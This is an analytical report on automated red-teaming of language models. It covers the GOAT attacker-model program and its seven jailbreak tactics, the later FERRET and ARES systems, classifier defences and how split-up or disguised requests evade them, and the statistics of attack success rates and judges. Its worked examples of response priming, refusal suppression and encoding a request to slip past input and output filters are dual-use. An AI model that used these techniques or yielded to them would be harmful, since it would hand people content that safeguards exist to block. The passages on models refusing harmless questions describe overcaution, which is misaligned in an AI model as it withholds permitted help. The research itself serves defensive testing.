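Pavlova and colleagues compiled the seven tactics for GOAT, a program in which an attacker model replaces the human tester. The model receives the tactics as written instructions, so a developer can add another by describing it in a paragraph, without training a model.

### How GOAT runs a conversation

Before a conversation starts, the attacker model receives a goal and a description of each tactic, with its name, a definition and some sample conversations. On every turn it then writes four things in a fixed order:

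1. an observation about the target's last reply
2. a thought about how close the conversation is to the goal
3. a strategy, which names the tactic or tactics to use next
4. the message itself.

GOAT keeps two records of the conversation. The attacker model's record includes its reasoning, but the target receives only the attacker's messages, so from the target's side the exchange looks like any other chat.

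Suppose the goal is the plum cake recipe, and the restaurant's chatbot has given the cake's history but declined to list its ingredients. The attacker model might note that the chatbot readily discusses the cake, note that the ingredients are still missing, and select response priming. Its next message would prompt the chatbot to start its reply with "The first thing into the bowl is". The program passes the chatbot's answer back to the attacker model, and the cycle repeats for up to five turns.

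The attacker model must not refuse to write these attacks. Pavlova's team used a "helpful-only" model with no special training in red teaming. Its developers had trained it to help with borderline requests whether or not the answer was safe. An attacker model also has to be fairly capable, because the instructions are long. Attacker models sometimes respond to their own strategy instead of carrying it out.

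A separate judge, Llama 3 70B with the standard JailbreakBench instructions, scored each conversation after it ended by comparing the original goal with one reply at a time. During the conversation, the attacker model had to assess its own progress, which saved computation but meant that it could continue after it had succeeded. In the propaganda conversation, GPT-3.5 had written what the goal required by the third turn, but the attacker model continued for two more. On the last turn, the attacker model used refusal suppression to forbid the kind of criticism GPT-3.5 had added to its previous answer, and GPT-3.5 left the criticism out.

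### The comparison with Crescendo

Pavlova's team tested GOAT on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, with ten conversations per behaviour. The targets were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. ASR@10 was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for GPT-4-Turbo. The lowest was 85%, for Llama 2 7B, the oldest Llama model tested. In the 2025 version of the paper, ASR@10 was 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 94% for GPT-4o.

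For comparison, the team ran Crescendo, an automated attack that Mark Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024. Crescendo starts with a harmless question, often about history or education, and escalates in small steps. GOAT had a higher success rate on every target, whether measured over one conversation or ten.

The comparison was partly fair, because both programs used the same attacker model and Crescendo kept its original instructions and its procedure for retrying after a refusal. But both could send only five requests per conversation, which probably hurt Crescendo more because it escalates gradually. Pavlova and colleagues found that Crescendo took more turns than GOAT to reach its best performance. The result therefore shows that GOAT is better within five requests. The team set the limit because Llama 2 7B can process only 4,096 tokens at once, and reports that GOAT also did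 better in a few longer tests on other models.

GOAT's results lack a simpler comparison with sending the same plain request many times. With ten conversations of five turns each, GOAT has up to fifty chances to get a harmful reply for each goal, so some of its success may come from the number of chances. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of the replies set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Many of those requests were not very harmful, so the figure makes the model look less safe than it is.

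In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to the same model 100 times each at an ordinary level of randomness. A model that graded the replies for detail and credibility found at least one success for half of the requests. Neither figure can be subtracted from GOAT's 85%, because the goals and judges differ too much. Both figures still show that a test like GOAT's needs a control in which someone sends the plain request just as often.

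### Which tactics GOAT chose

Pavlova's team also counted which tactics the attacker model used in its successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. It overwhelmingly started with a hypothetical scenario, and it often gave the target a persona. It added topic splitting, response priming and dual response on later turns, and by the last turn it was using the seven tactics much more evenly.

It is tempting to read this as a ranking, but a count of successes can't show how well a tactic works without a count of failures. Bayes' theorem gives the relationship:

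$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{tactic})=\frac{P(\text{tactic}\mid\text{success})\,P(\text{success})}{P(\text{tactic})}.$$

The team's count covers only successful conversations, so it doesn't show how often each tactic works. In an invented example, an attacker model starts each of 1,000 conversations with either a hypothetical or response priming. Of the 500 that succeed, 400 started with a hypothetical and 100 with priming. If the model used hypotheticals 880 times and priming 120 times, hypotheticals succeeded 45% of the time and priming 83%. If it used them 450 and 550 times, the rates were 89% and 18%. The chart of successful conversations would look the same in both cases.

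Timing makes the comparison even harder. A tactic that the attacker model saves for the fifth turn tends to be used on goals that four earlier messages failed to achieve, which makes it look less effective. Whatever those messages established also helps the tactic succeed, which has the opposite effect on the comparison.

The attacker model labeled its own tactics, and it did so loosely. In the propaganda conversation, its output twice named topic splitting as the tactic it would use, but neither message contained unrelated tasks or a divided word. Both messages only raised the subject indirectly.

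Running GOAT with only one tactic, or with all but one, and comparing the success rates could show how much each tactic contributes. Pavlova's team designed the instructions to make this easy, but published results only for all seven tactics together.

### The tactics in public testing tools

Companies can now test a chatbot with GOAT without writing any code. The version in garak takes its goals from JailbreakBench and allows five turns per conversation, as in the original experiment. Users can replace the tactic definitions with their own.

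Other default settings make it a much lighter test. It picks five goals at random instead of using all 100, and its attacker is a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, whereas Pavlova's team used a model trained to comply. The test also runs only if the user selects it. If GOAT had a 20% chance of achieving each goal, a run with five goals would achieve none of them about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx33\%$). A clean result with the default settings is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

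Unlike the original, garak's version stops a conversation when an internal judge reports success, and a separate detector then makes the final decision. This saves money but can hide the target's failures. If the judge mistakenly stops the conversation on the second turn, the detector will correctly reject that reply, but the test won't show what the fifth turn would have produced. The documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because one model in several roles may miss successful attacks.

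Promptfoo, another testing tool, offers GOAT with the same limit of five turns. Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* sorts the tactics into the three groups that Pavlova's team used and merges the thought and the strategy into one planning step. By default, the tool resends the whole conversation on every turn, so a company whose chatbot already stores the conversation has to change that setting.

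The same page advertises the 97% and 88% from 2024 as success rates against "modern LLMs". Those figures came from tests with a particular attacker model, set of goals and judge, and with ten conversations per goal. A company that runs the tool once on its own chatbot will probably get a lower success rate, and the difference wouldn't be a sign that its chatbot is unusually safe.

### FERRET

In March 2026 a group at Meta that included Pavlova published *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), a successor to GOAT that also uses images. *FERRET* keeps four of GOAT's seven tactics: refusal suppression, hypothetical, dual response and persona modification. Dual response is the only one of the three tactics central to this report that it keeps, and the paper gives no reason for dropping the other two. However, one of its three new image tactics is close to topic splitting, because it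 divides an unsafe instruction between the typed message and text inside a picture.

GOAT needs someone to supply a specific goal, whereas FERRET starts from a broad safety policy, such as one on privacy, and writes its own opening messages. It logs which openings worked and shows the attacker model examples from the log before the next attempt. It then continues each opening into a conversation, much as GOAT does, and encourages the attacker model to invent new tactics.

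The team compared FERRET with GOAT and with FLIRT, an older program that also learns from its log but sends only one message. All three used the same image and text tactics. The table shows the share of conversations that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as breaking a policy.

| Target model | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
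| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Most of FERRET's lead over FLIRT seems to come from using more than one turn. When FERRET was limited to one message on Llama Maverick, its success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.7%, less than a percentage point above FLIRT's.

People trained on the same policies then rated some of the conversations with Llama Maverick. They found violations in 27.4% of 1,000 FERRET conversations, compared with the classifier's 21.7%. For single messages, they found violations in 6% of FERRET's and 4.8% of FLIRT's, less than half the classifier's rates. Mehrabi and colleagues say that the human ratings agree with the automated ones. FERRET has a higher violation rate than FLIRT in both, but its lead in the human ratings of single messages is 15 violations to 12, with 250 examples each. The classifier also seems to understate the benefit of longer conversations, since the human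 raters found a much larger gap between one turn and three.

### Why 97% and 18% don't conflict

GOAT scored 97% in one Meta paper and 18.1% in another. Both figures can be right, because the experiments shared little beyond the attack program and a similar attacker model.

| | GOAT experiment, 2024 | FERRET experiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Three small Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo | Llama Maverick, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o |
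| Goals | 100 specific requests | Broad safety policies |
| Tactics | Seven, all text | Four text, three image |
| Turns per conversation | Up to 5 | 3 |
| Judge | Llama 3 70B, comparing each reply with the request | Llama Guard, checking the conversation against a policy |
| What the rate counts | Goals achieved at least once in ten conversations | Single conversations |

The 2025 version of the GOAT paper reports 94% for GPT-4o and the FERRET paper reports 15.2%, so newer targets can't fully explain the difference. However, OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests.

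The difference in goals probably matters more. JailbreakBench supplies a definite request, and the attacker model only has to find a way to get it answered. Mehrabi's team gave GOAT a policy as its goal, so the attacker model first had to come up with something that would violate it. GOAT was not designed to do that, and it had two fewer turns to recover from a bad start.

Changing the judge alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen's team tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model that grades how specific and convincing the replies are. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English. GOAT and FERRET both used models as judges, so the effect is probably much smaller there, but neither paper scored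 the same conversations with both judges.

The last row of the table accounts for much of the gap. If each conversation with Llama Maverick had an independent 18.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.181)^{10}\approx86\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 77% for Claude Haiku and 81% for GPT-4o. Counting successes by goal instead of by conversation could therefore make an unimpressive attack look almost certain to succeed.

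FERRET's team ran 3,900 conversations for each program and target, which by its description comes to 300 for each of 13 policies. Unless GOAT's successes were concentrated in very few policies, it broke nearly all 13 at least once. GOAT would therefore score close to 100% if one success in 300 attempts counted as breaking a policy, just as Pavlova's team counted a goal as achieved after one success in ten.

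### Why real attempts are not independent

The 86% is too high as an estimate of what GOAT would achieve in ten attempts. Some goals are harder than others, so a failed first attempt is a sign that the second will probably fail too. If the chance of success on goal $i$ is $p_i$, and the average over $n$ goals is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

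The inequality holds because extra attempts help less as $p_i$ rises. The two sides are equal only if every goal is equally hard.

By the same inequality, GOAT must have succeeded in at least about 25% of single conversations with GPT-4o on average to reach 94% over ten, provided that attempts at the same goal were independent. That is well above the 15.2% in the FERRET experiment. The number of attempts therefore explains much of the difference between 94% and 15.2%, and the goals, judges and other changes must explain the rest.

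Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a more realistic formula. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the success rate over $N$ attempts is

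$$\text{ASR@}N=1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt at a goal fails, given that $j$ attempts have already failed. The factors get closer to 1 as $j$ grows, because a larger share of the remaining goals are hard.

With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=1.81$, both within the range that Feng's team often found for real attacks, the average is again 18.1%, but ten attempts succeed on about 55% of goals instead of 86%. Reaching 86% would take more than 200 attempts. This example is illustrative because nobody has published the spread of difficulty in the FERRET experiment.

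Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng's team could predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of about two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, presumably because its chances of success were spread more evenly across goals.

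Even a Beta distribution can be too smooth to describe how success rates vary across goals. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on some goals at nearly every attempt, rarely on others, and never on a large share of them in 100 attempts. Fitting these results required adding a separate group of goals with no chance of success. If such a group makes up 30% of the goals, the overall success rate cannot exceed 70%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

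Attempts can depend on each other in other ways. GOAT's conversations all start from the same instructions and usually from the same tactic, so one weakness in the attacker model can spoil all ten conversations. FERRET learns from its log, which should make later attempts better than earlier ones. A company that notices an attack may close the account or change its filters, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

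### What automation gains and misses

A program can run thousands of conversations under the same conditions, which lets a developer compare two versions of a model or check that an old weakness has not returned. It also records every failure. Pavlova's team sees automation as a way to cover known risks so that human testers can spend their time looking for new ones.

GOAT is designed to imitate a human tester, but the GOAT paper doesn't compare it with people on the same goals and targets. The human study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues supports using several turns, but it doesn't support the claim that GOAT matches a person.

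One likely difference is that human testers remember what worked in earlier conversations, while GOAT starts each conversation with no memory of previous ones. The log in FERRET suggests that this matters. When the attacker model received only openings that had worked, FERRET succeeded on Llama Maverick 33.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a random mix of successes and failures and 16.2% for failures alone.

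Lack of variety is another weakness. Mehrabi's team measured how much the attacks differed in meaning, and GOAT's were the most alike on all three targets. A thousand similar conversations may reveal less about a model than a few dozen from people with different ideas. The similarity also limits what a low success rate can show, because the attacker model may have tried only variations of one approach that the target happens to resist.

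People still seem to be better at inventing tactics. All seven tactics in GOAT came from human testers or published research. FERRET encourages its attacker model to invent its own, but the team didn't test it without this feature, so it is unclear whether the invented tactics helped.

The conversations are still useful despite both weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", because one real failure shows a developer that a problem exists, even if nobody can say how common it is.

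### From transcripts to safety training

Pavlova and colleagues believe that training on conversations like GOAT's can fix the weaknesses it finds, though they didn't test this. Developers can't use the transcript of a successful attack as it is, because a model trained to imitate it would learn to give the harmful reply. They have to keep the conversation up to that reply and supply a better one. The two replies then form a pair for training.

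*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for single messages. Its program also repairs the reward model, which scores replies during training and so determines what the target learns. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, more training makes the target worse.

In ARES, an attacker model builds each request from a topic, a persona, a task and a tactic. The tactics are mostly kinds of framing, such as an educational case study, so they overlap little with response priming, topic splitting or dual response. The attacker model also writes one harmful and one safe reply to each request. ARES checks whether the target gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model scores a harmful reply too highly. It then uses the results to retrain the reward model, followed by the target.

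ARES concentrates on whatever has worked. After a successful attack, it raises the weight $w$ of each component used, which makes that component more likely to appear again:

$$w'=\min\left(w\left(1+0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5}+0.2\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},1\right)\right),\,0.15\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm rating, from 0 to 5, and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. The worst failures raise a weight by 40%. The cap of 0.15 keeps any one component from dominating.

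The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. In the first round, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a weakness. After one round of repair, only 4.3% of the attacks in a second round did. Since the same kind of attacker ran both rounds, that fall mostly shows the model had learned to resist this attacker. The share of safe replies on HarmBench, an outside set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%, which is better evidence of a general improvement. When components were chosen uniformly at random instead of by weight, the share reached only 88%.

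The model's refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 7% to 10%. They rose to 19% when the team left out a set of training examples meant to prevent needless refusals. Liang and colleagues think that removing the last few weaknesses would make the model too cautious to be useful. (They also compare ARES with a program called FERRET, but that is a different one, from 2024.)

Training data built from conversations like GOAT's would probably need the same kind of balance. If the model refuses in every example where the user dictates how the reply should begin, it may learn to refuse that instruction even when the request is harmless. The developer would have to include harmless examples of each tactic, such as a customer asking for a birthday message that starts with "Dear Anna".

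## How well do these tactics work on current models, and how reliable are the figures?

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on attacks that other models had written. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote these prompts under instructions to get past earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused, and includes two smaller models released later in September. OpenAI turned off its production filters for this test, so the figures describe the models alone.

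| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI groups these results by type of harm, not by tactic, so the table doesn't show how many of the attacker models' prompts used response priming, if any.

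Other developers also describe their safety tests in general terms. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test of whether single-message jailbreak templates get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety scores as changes relative to another model, and notes that they don't come from red teaming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model responds to prompts relating to the company's usage policy much as earlier models did. None of these results is a success rate for response priming, topic splitting or dual response.

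### Why the older model looks so weak

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra comes partly from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose two equally robust models each answer 10% of all jailbreak prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model answered, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%. OpenAI says in the system card that it expected low scores from the older models for this reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days before the release, gives the cyber figures of 91.5% and 59% without that explanation.

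Some of the improvement is probably real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the attackers used in training. The comparison among the three GPT-6 models is fairer, since nobody wrote the prompts to beat any of them, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

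The system card gives 95% confidence intervals, such as 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's cyber score. Their width suggests roughly 400 prompts per category. The intervals account for chance variation in which prompts the attackers wrote, but not for the effect of aiming those prompts at older models.

### Filters that read the conversation

An attacker who gets past a model's own refusals may still face separate classifiers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. A developer uses this list to generate many artificial examples, then trains one classifier on them to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's reply as it appears. If a new threat emerges, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

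In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In the first, a form of topic splitting, attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, such as computer code, and told the model to reassemble them. In the second, they had the model disguise its answer. In the restaurant example, a customer could hide the words "plum" and "cake" in a long wine list and ask the chatbot to write "sunshine" for plums and "snow" for flour, so that the input classifier would be checking what looked like a wine list and the output classifier what looked like a weather report.

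Anthropic's answer was an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the message that prompted it. This made the system more expensive, so the team also looked for ways to avoid running a large classifier on everything. The final version works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the protected model's internal activity during every reply and scores it for harm.
2. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
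3. The system combines the two scores as $z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$ and uses the result to decide whether to block the reply.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. It also tends to make different mistakes from the external classifier, so combining the two works better than combining two external classifiers.

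Training the probe posed a problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and the probe has to judge them partway through. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may start with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham's team averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position $t$ a weight in training of

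$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ was set to 1. A position that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe can therefore treat the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm costs it a great deal.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered people payment for successful attacks on each version. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

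| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. No method got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, while four methods had done so with the oldest system.

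The evidence on compute use is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per query than the older system, but this is based on counts of only 2 and 13 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. For the final version, that probability is about 15%. Pooling all three newer designs lowers it to just under 5%, which is more encouraging. However, the team changed the payments and the questions between rounds, and the systems protected different models.

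Most of the improvement in refusals did not come from the new design. The team compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma's team reported for the original system, but the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system was right to stop. Sharma's team reported a 23% increase in compute. If the older design in the table needed about the same amount of extra compute, the final version would add less than 1%.

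These classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, so they would not stop the propaganda poem from the GOAT experiment or most of the goals in a standard test set. On that subject, they should work well against response priming, because a dictated opening doesn't hide the answer that follows it. A classifier that reads the whole exchange would also check the harmful half of a dual response. Neither prediction comes from a direct test of these tactics.

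### One model, several levels of protection

OpenAI protects Astra with a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or computer security, and a slower reasoning model examines those that do. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity and pauses the reply if it seems about to turn harmful. A separate check then determines whether the reply may continue.

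Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with these protections in place, and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting the model to give help that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it able to do the work. That is much harder than getting a single harmful reply, so the result doesn't mean that Astra refused every harmful request.

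The instructions a product gives the model can also change an attack's success rate. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its website, where the model receives safety instructions, than through the API without them. Anthropic has also released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A single success rate for that model could badly misrepresent at least one of the two products.

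### Do weak tactics succeed together?

In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that techniques a model resists separately can succeed in combination. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no filters around it. They combined a contrast between a good and a bad answer, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The contrast is similar to dual response. In the restaurant example, the customer would ask for a training table that shows new waiters a proper reply about the plum cake next to an improper one.

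| Techniques used | Harm categories in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 of 7 |
| Contrast and self-assessment | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

The researchers summarize this as a rise from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with the combination. But contrast is the only technique they report testing alone. Without a result for self-assessment alone, it is unclear whether the techniques reinforced each other or self-assessment accounted for most of the increase. If two techniques succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, using both should succeed with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and only a higher rate would show that they reinforce each other. Adding the persona to the other two techniques did not raise the success rate.

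The percentages are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the success rate as a share of replies and describes 70 prompts, ten per category, but 14.3% and 71.4% are one-seventh and five-sevenths, so it may have counted categories instead. If one harmful reply was enough for a category to count, the best combination might have succeeded on as few as 5 of the 70 prompts. Seven categories is also a small sample. On that count, at least four must have changed between the first row and the last. If exactly four did, all four would change in the attacker's favour by chance one time in sixteen.

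Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, with the extra tasks using up reasoning that the model needs for safety, but they didn't measure this. Contrast alone succeeded in one of seven categories. That is the closest thing to a figure for dual response on a fairly recent model, but it is only one result from one small model.

### How judges err

A judge can miss harmful replies and can mistake harmless ones for harmful. Suppose the true success rate is $a$, the judge recognizes a share $s$ of the harmful replies, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The measured rate is then

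$$\hat a=s\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

With $s=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, a true rate of 60% is measured as 56%, close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1% is measured as almost 6%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are mistakes. The same judge can therefore be adequate for a model that is easy to attack and nearly useless for one that resists most attacks. Testers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people check a sample of verdicts, then recover the true rate as $a=(\hat a-f)/(s-f)$.

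Different judges make different mistakes. A program that searches for refusal phrases counts a useless reply as a successful attack if it contains none of those phrases. Rao's team found that a model acting as judge can itself be jailbroken by the attack it is grading.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, addresses the problem of useless replies. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

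$$(1-r)\,\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}.$$

Suppose the chatbot answers, "Happy to help! Take some plums, add love and bake until the angels sing." A phrase search would count this as a successful attack. A StrongREJECT judge might give it 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, for an overall score of 0.125. The full recipe with quantities could score 1 overall. This kind of grading showed that the translation attack in Nguyen's study achieved little.

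Anthropic's red-teaming judge compares each reply with what an unprotected model would write. Judge models first list the points a useful answer would contain, then count how many the reply includes. Setting the cut-off for success at half the points distorts the results, because a method that reliably obtained 45% of them on every question would count as a complete failure.

Computer security allows a more objective test, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. OpenAI judged some of its cyber jailbreaks by whether the model could still produce working exploits when jailbroken.

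### The jailbreak tax

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues gave the name "jailbreak tax" to the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked the answers against known solutions. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. The tax is the share of the original accuracy $A_0$ that is missing from the accuracy under attack, $A_J$:

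$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

Cunningham's team measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Its score fell to 32.3% in the format of one attack, a relative drop of 56%, and to 49% in the format of the other, a relative drop of 34%.

These percentages understate the loss because the test is four-option multiple choice, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy above that level fell by about 85% under the more damaging attack and by about half under the other. An attacker who got past every filter with the more damaging method would have received answers little better than guesses. The researchers still consider the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a method that does less damage to the model's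 performance.

The loss in answer quality probably varies a lot between the tactics in this report. A dictated opening changes only a few words and leaves the model free to answer normally, unless it also makes the model skip its reasoning. Breaking up one key term should have little effect on a capable model's answers. The attacks on Claude Opus 4 also disguised the output, which is likely to reduce quality more, but the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

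Ranking attacks by success rate alone can put them in the wrong order, because a successful attack can also make the model's answers less accurate. If one attack succeeds 80% of the time and 32.3% of the resulting answers are correct, an attempt gives a correct answer about 26% of the time. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time with 49% accuracy does slightly better, at about 29%.

### Goals, versions and attackers who adapt

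In OpenAI's fixed tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and 59.0% of the cyber prompts, a tenfold difference between subjects. Refusal rates also depend on who defines harm. Astra refused over 97% of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested it with those safeguards on, and it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The safeguards are very unlikely to have made Astra more willing to answer, so the two organisations must have used quite different requests or applied different standards for refusal.

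Versions of a model with the same name can behave differently. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. It also advises readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

Tests with fixed prompts measure how a model handles known attacks. When OpenAI replayed known cyber jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on, none led to a qualifying exploit, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. OpenAI's automated search for new methods did find jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks. Its testers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. One part of the automated testing took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia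 A100 chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack.

Similarly, Anthropic's paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two external classifiers, but experts working outside the paid programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons within one experiment are usually the safest, unless the tester chose the prompts because they had worked against one of the models. Comparisons between papers are much harder because even the units differ.

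| Test | What the testers attacked | How the attacker worked | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed prompts | Model alone | Prompts written in advance | Prompts refused |
| OpenAI, several turns | Model alone | Adapts to each reply | Cases in which all $n$ attempts failed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Model with classifiers | People searching for a universal method | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
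| Shida and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b alone | Prompts written in advance | Apparently, harm categories out of seven |

Anthropic's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5% failure rate on cyber prompts. In Anthropic's test, a vulnerability is a method that works on most of eight difficult questions, and the query count includes all the failed experiments on the way to finding one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes the same problem with older models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported attack success over campaigns of 200 attempts, with an attacker that learned as it went, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

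A comparison between papers can still be sound if every known difference favours the attack with the lower success rate. If one attack succeeds more often than another on the same version of a model, despite harder goals, fewer attempts and a stricter judge, it is very likely the better attack, though the size of its lead remains unknown. When some differences favour one attack and some favour the other, as they do between GOAT's 97% and any of the results in this table, the higher figure is little evidence of a better attack.
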